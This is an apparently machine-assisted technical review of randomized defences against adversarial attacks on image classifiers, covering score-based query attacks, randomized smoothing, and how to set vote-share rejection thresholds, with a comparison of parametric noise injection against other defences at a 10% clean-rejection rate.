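A weaker guarantee holds for every random choice among classifiers. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) shows that such a mixture is never less robust than its worst member, because one change has to work against all the members at once. Averaging the members' scores into a single fixed classifier carries no such guarantee, and the paper constructs a case in which the averaged classifier is less robust than either of its two members.

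*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) makes the case against randomness. It shows that for any random two-class classifier, there is a deterministic one that is at least as robust. It also describes where to find the deterministic one for several types of random classifier, including networks with noise on their parameters or input.

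Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the random classifier answers "positive" for image *x*. Each threshold *t* between 0 and 1 defines a fixed classifier that answers "positive" whenever *p*(*x*) is above *t*. Suppose an attacker can push *p* down to 0.7 on a positive image, but no lower. The random classifier then fails on that image 30% of the time, and the 30% of fixed classifiers with thresholds of 0.7 or more always fail on it. These rates also match for negative images, so the fixed classifiers are, on average, exactly as robust as the random one, and at least one of them must do as well or better.

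Suppose 60% of the images in the game are positive. A fixed rule that outputs "positive" unless both classifiers output "negative" gets every attacked positive image right and every attacked negative image wrong. It scores 60%, compared with 50% for the coin toss.

This argument assumes that attacks carry no penalty, whereas Pinot and colleagues penalise the attacker for every change. This favours the random classifier, because the attacker incurs the full penalty for a change that works only part of the time. With equal numbers of positive and negative images and a penalty of 0.1, the attacker's net gain per image is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 against the coin toss. Against the fixed rule, it is 0.9 on the negative images and nothing on the positive ones, or 0.45 on average. In two-class problems, then, a hidden draw has value of its own only if attacks are penalised.

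With more than two classes, a single threshold can't determine the label, and randomness can help even when attacks take no effort. Suppose three images from three classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 2ε, and the attacker can move each image by ε. Any two images can then meet at the midpoint between them. A fixed classifier must give each midpoint one label, so it can protect only one of the three images, and its accuracy is 33%. A classifier that picks at random between the two possible labels at each midpoint has an accuracy of 50%.

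*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies such cases with graph theory and concludes that randomisation can play a crucial role. The triangle example, however, depends on measuring changes by their Euclidean length. Under the per-pixel limit used for CIFAR-10, three images that can meet in pairs can also all meet at one point, so the random classifier loses its advantage. It keeps the advantage in other arrangements, such as a ring of five images where each can meet only its two neighbours. There, a fixed classifier protects two of the five, or 40%, and a random one still scores 50%.

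### Attackers who see only the output scores

Noise does more harm to attackers who cannot compute gradients and must estimate them from the network's answers. A common method compares the scores for two nearby images:

$$g = \frac{J(x+\mu u)-J(x)}{\mu}\,u,$$

where *J* is the attacker's objective, such as the lead of the correct class over the runner-up, *u* is a random direction and μ is a small step. If each answer carries independent noise with standard deviation *s*, the difference carries noise of √2 *s*, and dividing by μ magnifies it.

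Suppose the true slope along *u* is 1, the step μ is 0.001 and *s* is 0.01. The true difference between the two scores is 0.001, but the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the attacker gets the sign right 53% of the time. Getting it right 98% of the time takes about 800 repeats at each of the two points, or 1,600 queries for one direction. The number of queries grows with the square of *s*/μ. A step ten times as long needs eight repeats at each point, but it measures the slope less accurately if the objective is curved. A white-box attacker computes the gradient directly, without dividing by μ.

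This advantage can disappear with PNI's released code, which shares one draw of weight noise across a batch. If an attacker can get both images into the same batch, both outputs come from the same noisy network, and much of the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one from the other.

Other query attacks don't use the gradient. The Square attack, for example, changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if the score of the correct class falls relative to the others. The injected noise makes the attack keep some changes that have no effect and discard some that work.

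Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, compared several random defences against the Square attack, including one that they designed. A network turns its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities, and random logit scaling (RLS) first multiplies all the logits by one random positive number *m*. If *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the probabilities of two classes, the scaled ones satisfy

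$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'}=\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{m}.$$

With two classes at 75% and 25%, *m* = 0.5 gives 63% and 37%, while *m* = 2 gives 90% and 10%. The order of the classes never changes, so RLS has no effect on accuracy. It makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove any of them. Repeated runs always give the same label, so RLS can't provide a warning signal for rejecting inputs.

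The table shows how often the attack succeeded against a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training when the attack averaged *k* outputs at every step. The perturbation limit was 0.05, larger than the usual 8/255. Tests with *k* of 10 or less used 2,000 images and at most 1,000 steps, and the others used 1,000 images.

| Defence | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 25 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
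| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
| Noise on the output scores | 56.5% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Noise on a late feature layer | 58.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
| RLS, *m* from 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| RLS, *m* from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

Dashtbani and colleagues summarise the attack's success rates for *k* = 10 as almost 80% against input noise and 70% against output or feature noise. More averaging raised the rates further, up to 97%, but they dropped at *k* = 100, probably because the limit of 10,000 queries per image left the attacker only 100 steps.

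Averaging requires the attacker to make many more queries. Without a defence, the Square attack succeeded on every image after 115 queries on average. Against the weaker input noise, with *k* = 25, successful attacks took 1,264 queries on average, about eleven times as many. The extra queries matter if a service charges for them or monitors for long runs of similar images, but they do not stop a patient attacker. Dashtbani and colleagues did not test PNI, and feature noise is the most similar of these defences to it.

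An attacker may also be able to defeat RLS with fewer queries than averaging needs. RLS multiplies all the logits by the same *m*, so *m* cancels when the attacker divides the gap between the first and second class by the gap between the first and third. Logits of 4, 3 and 0 give a ratio of 1/4, and so do 8, 6 and 0. The ratio falls to zero as the second logit approaches the first, so the attacker can compute a usable objective from a single query. Dashtbani and colleagues' adaptive test of RLS used averaging, not this ratio.

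### Misleading the attacker without noise

A defence can also change the scores in a fixed way. Repeating a query then returns the same scores, so an attacker cannot average the change away as they could with random noise. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that is already trained. For each image, the method computes how the logits respond to changes in the pixels. It then looks for altered probabilities from which an attacker would estimate a gradient pointing away from the true one, while limiting the total change in the probabilities and keeping the top class the same.

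With 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, the Square attack succeeded on 99.4% of images without a defence, 80.5% with input noise, 47.3% with RLS and 30.7% with gradient confusion. Clean accuracy did not change, and running the network took about 15% longer.

Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet vision transformer. One averaged ten answers per step, and the other, the Pendulum attack, reverses its search direction whenever it stops making progress. The more successful of the two reached 30.1% against gradient confusion and 36.2% against RLS. The figure for gradient confusion is probably too low as a worst case, because in their main results for the same network, the ordinary Square attack with a per-pixel limit, which an attacker could use instead, succeeded on 33.8% of images. Neither adaptive attack was tailored to gradient confusion. Averaging its identical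 answers only wastes queries, and Dashtbani and colleagues had designed the Pendulum attack for another defence.

The bias is modest in some cases. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the suggested gradient was off by 25 to 28 degrees on average. A step 28 degrees off still makes 88% of the progress of a step in the correct direction. For random search, Javeri and colleagues prove that the chance of misjudging a small step is at least the angle divided by 180 degrees, which is about 15% here. They acknowledge that the angles do not establish why the defence works.

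AAA-sine, the Pendulum attack's original target, shows how a fixed distortion can fail. It bends the attacker's objective into a wave, so that real progress sometimes looks like a setback. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) independently used the same direction-reversing tactic as Pendulum and cut AAA-sine's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. Their alternative defence breaks the wave into disconnected pieces, so that neither direction is reliable. Like RLS and gradient confusion, it leaves the predicted labels unchanged, so it gives no protection against attacks that use only the label.

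### Submitting the same image again

Fresh noise on every run has a cost that fixed defences avoid, because an attacker who can resubmit an image needs only one lucky draw. If each draw gives a wrong label with probability *q*, the chance of at least one wrong label in *n* tries is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With *q* = 0.2, an attacker who tries ten times succeeds at least once with probability 0.89. Against the coin toss in the two-classifier game, that probability is 0.999. Robust accuracy measured on single runs therefore overstates the protection when an attacker needs only one success, for example to get a banned picture past a filter.

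Voting helps as long as most draws are right. With *q* = 0.2, a majority of 25 draws is wrong about 0.04% of the time, and the chance of at least one wrong majority in ten submissions is about 0.4%. The defender must run the model 25 times per answer.

The defender could instead compute the noise from the image, so that the same image always gets the same draw. An attacker then can't get a new draw by resubmitting the same image, but can get one by changing a single pixel by one brightness level.

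*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes drawing the noise a fixed number of times in advance and taking a majority vote over those draws for every input, so a given image always gets the same label. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. For example, if a noisy classifier labels an image correctly in at least 70% of draws under each of a million possible changes, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 230 fixed draws are enough to make the vote correct under all of them with 99% probability. There are vastly more ways to change a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 levels per colour value, and for these the same bound gives about 109,000 draws. Fixing the draws also removes the advantage against query attacks, because the attacker can then compare nearby images exactly.

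### Noise that comes with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing, which votes over many noisy copies of the input image, does not depend on hiding the draw. Its protection comes from the overlap between the noisy versions of the original image and those of the attacked one. If the correct label wins a share *p* of the draws on image *x*, and the Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ, its share on the attacked image is at least

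$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is again the standard Gaussian distribution function and ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change. The label therefore keeps its majority as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, no change to the input shorter than 0.32 can alter the vote. This holds for any network because the argument uses only the noise distribution.

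The system has to estimate *p* from a finite number of draws. Even if 100,000 draws all agree, it can be 99.9% confident only that *p* is above 0.99993, which certifies a distance of 0.95. That is well short of the 1.7 that an attacker can move a CIFAR-10 image within the usual per-pixel limit. More noise would increase the certified distance, but it would also make the images harder to classify.

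A smoothing-style guarantee is hard to get for PNI-W because its noise is in the weights. Smoothing adds noise to the input, so the noise and the attacker's change are in the same units. In PNI-W, nothing limits how far a change to the image can move the activations compared with the noise, so the noisy networks may all agree on a clean image and still all switch to the same wrong label after a small change. PNI's noise is learned, but this is not the obstacle, because its distribution is known once training is over.

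A designer can obtain a guarantee for noise on activations by bounding how much the earlier layers amplify a change in the input, as Lecuyer and colleagues did for PixelDP. PNI-A has no such bound, and the size of its noise depends on the activations, which the attacker can influence. PNI-I comes closest to smoothing because it adds noise only to the image. It would still need a noise level that does not vary with the input and a vote over enough draws to estimate *p*.

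## Setting a threshold that rejects a chosen share of correct clean predictions

PNI does not certify that a prediction is robust, but repeated runs on the same input show how easily its noise changes the prediction. A system can reject a prediction when the runs disagree too much. The designer sets the cut-off so that the system rejects no more than a chosen share of correct predictions on clean inputs.

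### Counting votes

Suppose the network labels image *x* *N* times, with new noise on each run, and *n*_c of the runs return class *c*. The vote share is

$$v(x)=\frac{1}{N}\max_c n_c.$$

The system's answer is the class with the most votes, and *v* is its score. If 100 runs give 62 votes for "cat", 30 for "dog" and 8 for "deer", the answer is "cat" with a score of 0.62.

This score is only an estimate of the share of runs that the class would win if the runs continued indefinitely. If that long-run share is *p*, the standard error over *N* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). With 100 runs it is 0.05 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.03 at *p* = 0.9, and halving it takes four times as many runs. An image with a long-run share of 0.6 can easily score 0.55 in one test and 0.65 in another, so a system with a threshold between those values may accept the image once and reject it the next time.

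The score is also too high on average for images near a tie, because the system picks the winner after counting the votes. When two classes each have a 50% chance of winning any one draw, the leader gets an average of 54 votes in 100 draws and 6.2 votes in 10 draws.

An alternative score is the highest class probability after averaging the softmax outputs over the runs. The two scores can rank images differently. The vote share doesn't account for how narrowly each run was decided, so an image that gets a 51% probability of "cat" on every run has a vote share of 1 but a mean probability of only 0.51. The mean probability can obscure how often the label changed. If 70 runs give "cat" 99% and the other 30 give it 5%, the mean probability is 0.71 and the vote share is 0.70.

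*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) compares rejection by vote share with rejection by mean probability on the paper's own defence, FLSS, which adds noise to a single feature layer. Rejecting by vote share improved robust accuracy more. The paper doesn't explain why, and the ranking might differ for PNI, whose noise affects many layers.

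The votes also give evidence of whether the leading class is really ahead. Addepalli and colleagues apply a binomial test to the two largest counts, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both classes were equally likely. For 54 votes against 46, that probability is 48%, so the lead could easily be due to chance. For 65 against 35, it is about 0.4%. A system that accepts an image with 54 votes therefore accepts a label that might well change if it repeated the 100 runs.

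### Measuring the shift from a noise-free run

An earlier design, *HASI* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021), compares noisy runs with a noise-free run instead of with each other. It first runs the network without noise and records the class probabilities. It then runs the network again with a random part of its weights dropped, and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities to get the shift. If the first run gives two classes 90% and 10% and the noisy run gives them 60% and 40%, the shift is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, out of a maximum of 2.

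HASI accepts an image when the shift is below a lower threshold and flags it as an attack when the shift is above an upper one, so easy images need few runs. When the shift falls between the two, HASI runs the network again with new noise and compares the average shift with a second, more conservative pair of thresholds.

A fixed amount of noise did not separate clean images from attacked ones. At 10% noise, both kinds shifted very little and by almost the same amount. At 90%, both shifted more but still overlapped. Samavatian and colleagues therefore added more noise when the noise-free prediction was more confident. This method detected 86% of attacked images on one ImageNet network and 88% on another, and falsely flagged 6% of clean images.

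An attack designed to keep the shift small reduced detection to 81% and 39% at its strongest setting, but it also changed the images much more. On an ordinary graphics processor, HASI took up to 20 times as long as a single run. A purpose-built accelerator that skips the dropped weights reduced this to between 1.6 and 2 times.

PNI could supply the same score, because turning its noise off gives a noise-free reference. But both scores fail to flag an attacked image that lies deep inside the region of a wrong class, because its label is stable across repeated runs and its shift is small.

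### The cost of the runs, and reusing the draws

FLSS adds noise just before the final part of the network. The system computes everything up to that point once and repeats only the rest, so 100 draws add about 2% to the computation. PNI usually adds noise from the first layer onwards, so no computation can be reused between runs, and 100 votes require 100 full passes. Running the passes in parallel reduces the time but not the computation.

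The system can save some runs by stopping early. If it needs 54 votes out of 100 to accept a label, it can stop as soon as a class reaches 54, because no other class can then overtake it. An image on which every run agrees therefore needs only 54 runs. The system can also reject an image as soon as no class can reach 54.

Another option is to reuse one set of *N* draws for every image, as *Distributional Adversarial Loss* proposes. Addepalli and colleagues also suggest this, to make the output repeatable. With PNI, the system can store the draws compactly as the seeds of its random number generator. The sampling error remains, though. An image with a long-run share of 0.6 may score 0.55 with these draws, and if so, it will score 0.55 every time.

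Reused draws have the advantage that the designer can fit the threshold to the same draws the system will use later. With fresh draws, the noise that PNI's released code shares across a batch can lower the scores of a whole calibration batch and make the threshold too low for later images.

### The quantile rule

Once every image has a score, the threshold follows from a simple procedure:

1. Fix the trained network, its noise scales and the number of runs.
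2. Run the network *N* times on each image in a clean validation set, and record the winning class and its number of votes.
3. Keep only the images whose winning class is correct.
4. Sort these images by their number of votes.
5. Take as the threshold *t* the highest number of votes for which the correct images with at most *t* votes stay within the limit.
6. In use, refuse every image whose winning class has at most *t* votes.

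The procedure uses no attacked images and does not change the network. In step 3, "correct" must mean that the majority vote is correct, because that is the label the system would output.

The rule comes from confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), a defence without random noise at test time. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained a network to be unsure about attacked images instead of getting them right. On a clean image, the target is full probability for the correct class. On an attacked image, the target moves towards equal probabilities for all classes as the change to the image grows. The correct class keeps a weight of

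$$\lambda = \left(1-\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)^{10},$$

and the classes share the rest equally. For a change of a tenth of the limit, λ is 0.35. At half the limit it is 0.001, so the target is practically uniform. The score is the network's highest class probability on a single run, and the system refuses images with a low one.

Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the system accepts 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly. They consider it unacceptable to reject many of these images, so they do not report the usual summary of a detector's performance over all possible thresholds. They also tried accepting 98% and 95%, but robustness improved only slightly, while the system rejected two and five times as many correctly classified clean images.

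In Stutz and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, the effect of rejection depended heavily on the score. With CCAT, the error rate on clean images fell from 10.1% without rejection to 6.7% among accepted images. With adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, it fell only from 16.6% to 15.5%. These figures imply that CCAT rejected wrong predictions on about 3.7% of all clean images and correct predictions on 0.9%. The other network rejected wrong predictions on about 1.5% and correct ones on nearly the same share as CCAT. An ordinary network under the same 1% rule had an error rate of 100% on attacked images, since the rule only limits how many correct clean predictions are rejected and any protection has to come from the score.

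### Ten per cent of which images

Addepalli and colleagues adopted the rule but allowed up to 10% of all clean images to be both correctly classified and rejected, whereas Stutz and colleagues' 1% is a share of the correctly classified ones. For a network with clean accuracy *a*, a limit of *r* on all images corresponds to a limit of *r*/*a* on correctly classified images. At an accuracy of 85%, 10% of all images is 11.8% of the correctly classified ones. One FLSS network had a clean accuracy of only 47.5% on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, so the same limit allowed the system to reject up to 21% of its correct predictions.

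As an invented example of how this changes the threshold, suppose the network, with 100 runs per image, classifies 850 of 1,000 validation images correctly. The table shows how many of those 850 images the system rejects at each threshold.

| Refuse at or below | Correct images refused | Share of all 1,000 images | Share of the 850 correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 votes | 84 | 8.4% | 9.9% |
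| 54 votes | 90 | 9.0% | 10.6% |
| 55 votes | 97 | 9.7% | 11.4% |
| 56 votes | 104 | 10.4% | 12.2% |

"10% rejection" is ambiguous unless the report says whether it means 10% of all images or 10% of correctly classified images. Here, the first allows 100 refusals and gives a threshold of 55, while the second allows 85 and gives a threshold of 53.

The clean-rejection rate could also mean the share of all clean images that the system refuses, whether or not it classified them correctly. If 60 of the 150 misclassified images have at most 55 votes, a threshold of 55 refuses 157 of the 1,000 images, or 15.7%. Many detectors of adversarial images use this share as their false-alarm rate. It counts the 60 refusals of wrong answers as errors, although they raise the accuracy on accepted images from 85% to 89%.

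Addepalli and colleagues chose their denominator so that every defence may reject the same number of correct predictions on a given dataset. A less accurate network may then reject a larger share of its correct predictions and keep only those with the highest scores, which can raise its accuracy on accepted images. Limiting the share of correct predictions rejected avoids this effect, but allows a more accurate network to reject more of them in total. Both limits are acceptable, but the choice affects comparisons between networks of very different accuracy.

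### How close the rate comes on new images

The threshold meets its limit exactly on the validation set. On new images the rate will differ somewhat. Suppose there are *n* correct validation images, with no two scores equal, and the system refuses any image that scores below the *k*-th smallest. Add one new correct image from the same source, scored in the same way. It is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined order, and the system refuses it if it takes one of the lowest *k*. The chance of refusal is therefore

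$$\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

With 850 correct images and *k* = 85, this is 85/851, or 9.99%.

That figure is an average over all the validation sets that the designer might have collected. The designer has only one, and its refusal rate *R* on new correct images follows a beta distribution with standard deviation

$$\mathrm{sd}(R)=\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n+2}},\qquad q=\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

In the example, this is about 1 percentage point, so the true rate will usually be between 8% and 12%. To be 95% sure that the rate is at most 10%, a designer has to reject predictions scoring below the 71st smallest score instead of the 85th, which lowers the average rate to 8.3%.

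A lower limit on the share of correct clean predictions rejected requires more held-out images, because fewer of them determine the threshold. Stutz and colleagues set their threshold using 1,000 held-out test images. On CIFAR-10, about 900 of these are classified correctly, so the threshold for a 1% limit depends on the nine lowest scores. The share actually rejected then has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, a third of the limit.

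In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) proved the corresponding result for a detector that flags high scores, and measured the spread. Their detector looks for inconsistencies between the layers of a network. They set a threshold that aimed to flag 5% of all clean CIFAR-10 images, and repeated this 100 times for each of several validation set sizes. The table compares their measurements with the formula.

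| Images used to set the threshold | Standard deviation from the formula | Measured standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 250 | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 500 | 1.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |
| 2,500 | 0.4 points | 0.25 points |

The measured values are a little lower, especially for the largest set. One likely reason is that the repeated samples came from the same pool of 5,000 images and overlapped. When Yun and colleagues used the whole pool, the false-alarm rate on 5,000 other images was 5.58%.

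A small validation set can make a stated limit on false alarms unreliable. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector for models that process both images and text. SAEgis counts how many of 256 attack-related internal features an image activates, and flags the image if the count is above the 98% quantile for clean images. The paper presents this as limiting false alarms to at most 2% of clean images, but the quantile comes from only 100 images. If the threshold is the 98th of the 100 counts, sorted from lowest to highest, a new clean image exceeds it with probability 3/101, or about 3%. For a single set of 100 images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%. Using the 99th count would lower the average to 2%, but the rate would still vary widely from one set to another.

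### Tied votes and changes to the system

The formula assumes that no two scores are equal, but vote counts are whole numbers, so ties are common. In the invented example, six correct images have exactly 54 votes. The system has to refuse all six or none, so it can refuse 84 or 90 correct images but not 85. The 85th smallest score is 54, and refusing only images strictly below it gives the threshold of 53 again. Yun and colleagues note that ties make this strict version cautious, so the average refusal rate on new correct images is at most *k*/(*n* + 1) rather than exactly equal to it.

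If the designer needs a rate closer to the limit, the mean class probability can break the ties. The system would then refuse whichever of the images tied at 54 votes has the lowest mean probability. Refusing one in six of the tied images at random would give the same rate, but the choice would be arbitrary.

A threshold is valid only for the number of runs used to set it, even when it is written as a share of the votes. For example, "cat" might win 60% of all draws on some image and "dog" the other 40%. With 100 runs and a threshold of 53 votes, the system refuses this image about 9% of the time. With 25 runs and a threshold of 13 votes, which is nearly the same share, it refuses the image 19% of the time. The smaller sample varies more, so the system refuses more images by chance. The smaller sample also has a larger upward bias for near-ties, which raises some scores. A single factor cannot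 correct for both effects, so the designer has to repeat the whole procedure with the new number of runs.

The same applies after retraining, after a change in how the system resizes or compresses images, and after any change to the noise. Each requires new scores, because the old ones came from a different system.

The limit is also an average over all correctly classified images. A threshold that rejects 10% overall may reject far more cats than ships if cats are harder for the network to classify, and only class-specific thresholds would equalise the rejection rates.

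### Multiplying the noise at test time

A designer can also change the scores themselves by multiplying all the learned noise scales by a factor *c* when the network is in use, so that each α becomes *c*α. Unlike setting the threshold, which only decides which predictions to withhold, this changes the votes and may change the labels, the accuracy and the success of an attack. It also makes the old threshold invalid.

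The four-weight unit from the earlier worked example shows how the factor affects the scores. Its original input lies two standard deviations of the noise from the boundary between the labels, and the adversarial input lies about one standard deviation from it. The table gives the long-run vote share for both.

| Factor *c* | Original input | Moved input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 97.9% | 2 points |
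| 1 | 97.7% | 84.6% | 13 points |
| 2 | 84.1% | 69.5% | 15 points |
| 4 | 69.1% | 60.1% | 9 points |

Both inputs get almost unanimous votes when there is little noise and approach an even split when there is a lot, so their scores differ most at intermediate noise levels. Doubling the noise adds only two points to the difference and makes both scores less precise.

Too little noise can leave the rule unable to reach the chosen rejection rate. If 95% of the correct clean images get all 100 votes, only 5% have a lower count. The system can then reject those 5% or reject everything, but it cannot reject 10%. An image can get a unanimous vote even if the noise occasionally changes its label. One that keeps its label in 99.9% of draws gets 100 identical votes about 90% of the time, but 1,000 identical votes only about 37% of the time. Increasing the runs from 100 to 1,000 can therefore break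 up the ties without changing the noise, but it takes ten times as much computation.

Too much noise can lower accuracy in a deep network, because large disturbances in one layer pass through the later layers and can make a wrong class the most frequent one. This does not happen in the example with one unit, where the majority always matches the noise-free label. Addepalli and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 32/255 to the images given to networks trained without it. Less noise led to very few rejections, and more noise considerably reduced accuracy on clean images.

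With PNI, multiplying every layer's noise scale by the same factor does not affect all layers equally. In Rakin and colleagues' ResNet-20, doubling every scale raises the noise's share of the weight variance in the fifth layer from 37% to 70%, but most other layers still have almost no noise. The factor would act mainly through the fifth layer, and the network could lose accuracy before the other layers contributed anything to the score.

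Addepalli and colleagues tried the factor on FLSS. Doubling the noise lowered its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.5% to 77.7% when the system classified every image. With the 10% limit in place, robust accuracy on accepted inputs rose from 54.1% to 56.2%, and larger factors brought no further improvement. The researchers credit the doubled noise with the gain, but the system with ordinary noise rejected images by class probability and the one with doubled noise rejected them by vote share, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the noise.

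To choose *c* fairly, the designer would use validation images. For each candidate factor, they would rescore the clean images, set a new threshold and measure the accuracy under attack. The adversarial images would also have to be built against the multiplied noise, since those built against the original noise may be poorly suited to the changed network.

### When clean images change

The quantile rule works only if later images resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Yun and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to clean images and keeping only those whose predicted label stayed the same. With a threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of clean images, the false-alarm rate was 4.77% for noise of up to 4/255, 4.46% for 8/255 and 17.51% for 32/255. With a threshold set for 1%, the rate at 32/255 was 12.38%, a larger proportional increase.

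Other everyday changes had very different effects on the same 5% threshold.

| Change to the clean images | False alarms with the original threshold | After resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

CCAT is even more sensitive. Addepalli and colleagues applied its 1% threshold to CIFAR-10 images with random noise of just 1/255, and it rejected 78.6% of them. An ordinary network still classified 92.4% of such images correctly. CCAT learns to lower its confidence when an image has changed slightly, and harmless noise can evidently lower it just as an attack does.

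Neither study measured how a vote-share threshold drifts for PNI. PNI is trained on attacked images and with noise inside the network, which may make its scores steadier than CCAT's. But if a disturbance moves images closer to the boundaries between labels, their vote shares will fall and the system will reject more of them.

When Yun and colleagues reset the threshold on images with the new disturbance, the false-alarm rate returned to around 5% in all five cases. However, the images used to reset it must cover the whole range of conditions. In a related test with a simplified score, a threshold set only on noisy images raised false alarms on 66% of cropped images. A threshold set on a mix of cropped, flipped and noisy images kept the rate between 4% and 6% for each type.

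Resetting the threshold is also harder for the rule used with PNI than for an ordinary detector. Yun and colleagues' threshold requires only clean images, but the rule used with PNI limits how many correct predictions are rejected, so someone has to label a sample of the new images to measure that number.

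## How parametric noise injection performs at a 10% clean-rejection rate

PNI did badly in what seems to be its only published test with a reject option, which Addepalli and colleagues presented at a CVPR workshop in 2021. With rejections limited to 10% of correctly classified clean images, PNI's robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images it accepted was 34.69%, compared with 59.40% for plain adversarial training with a threshold on softmax confidence (the highest class probability). But PNI was only one of nine baselines in a supplementary table, and parts of the comparison probably put it at a disadvantage.

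### Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing

FLSS, the study's own defence, adds noise to one feature layer near the end of a ResNet-18. For each image *x*, the network computes 512 means μ(*x*) and 512 spreads *s*(*x*). The rest of the network then receives

$$z = \mu(x) + s(x)\odot\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. PNI, by contrast, learns its noise scales once and uses them for every image.

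Training makes two updates per batch, one on attacked images and one on clean images. The attack takes 10 steps of PGD, then an eleventh step of adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which shifts the network's weights to raise the loss. All eleven steps use the same draw of ε, so the attack has a fixed target, whereas PNI's training attack draws new noise at every step.

FLSS has four penalties in addition to the classification loss. Addepalli and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured robust accuracy on accepted inputs. With all four penalties, it was 56.16%.

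| Penalty on | Robust accuracy without it |
|---|---|
| Features that depart from a standard Gaussian distribution | 54.84% |
| Differences between the features of a clean image and its attacked version | 41.92% |
| Differences between predictions with and without noise, on attacked images | 52.42% |
| Differences between predictions with and without noise, on clean images | 53.85% |

At test time, FLSS takes 100 draws and accepts the most frequent label if it has at least 33 votes on CIFAR-10, or at least 24 on CIFAR-100. The label therefore doesn't need a majority. For example, a CIFAR-10 image with 34 votes for "cat", 33 for "dog" and 33 for "deer" would be accepted as "cat".

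### What the measures count

Addepalli and colleagues attacked each image in five ways, with a limit of 8/255. They used PGD, two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size (APGD), the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) and the Square attack. The first four took 100 steps each and the Square attack 5,000 queries. The study then reports three shares of the test set:

- FC, the images that the system accepts and labels correctly under every attack;
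- FW, the images that it accepts and labels wrongly under at least one attack;
- MPR, the maximum percentage rejection, which covers the images that it rejects under at least one attack.

Robust accuracy on accepted inputs is

$$\frac{FC}{FC+FW}.$$

For PNI, FC was 25.31% and FW was 47.67%. Of the 10,000 test images, the system always accepted and correctly classified 2,531, and it accepted a wrong label at least once for 4,767. The ratio is 2,531/7,298, or 34.68% (34.69% in the study). It excludes the other 2,702 images, which the system rejected under at least one attack and never accepted with a wrong label.

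PNI's MPR was 64.79%, so an attacker could get almost two thirds of the images rejected. Some of these images also count towards FW, because an image can be rejected under one attack and accepted with a wrong label under another.

The table gives the results for all ten defences. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images. The defences with input noise use the test-time noise of up to 32/255 mentioned earlier and count votes over 100 noisy copies of each image.

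| Defence | Score for rejection | FC | FW | Robust accuracy on accepted inputs | MPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing, ordinary training | Votes | 14.47% | 75.00% | 16.17% | 58.16% |
| **PNI-W** | Based on PNI's noise | 25.31% | 47.67% | **34.69%** | 64.79% |
| TRADES with randomised smoothing | Votes | 41.48% | 42.69% | 49.28% | 44.52% |
| TRADES, input noise | Votes | 42.24% | 40.85% | 50.83% | 40.92% |
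| Adversarial training, input noise | Votes | 41.88% | 39.23% | 51.63% | 45.32% |
| Adversarial training | Softmax | 44.03% | 30.09% | 59.40% | 41.20% |
| TRADES | Softmax | 44.15% | 26.94% | 62.10% | 41.19% |
| AWP | Softmax | 44.06% | 25.45% | 63.38% | 40.55% |
| CCAT | Softmax | 0.00% | 1.85% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| FLSS | Votes | 51.10% | 19.46% | 72.40% | 37.69% |

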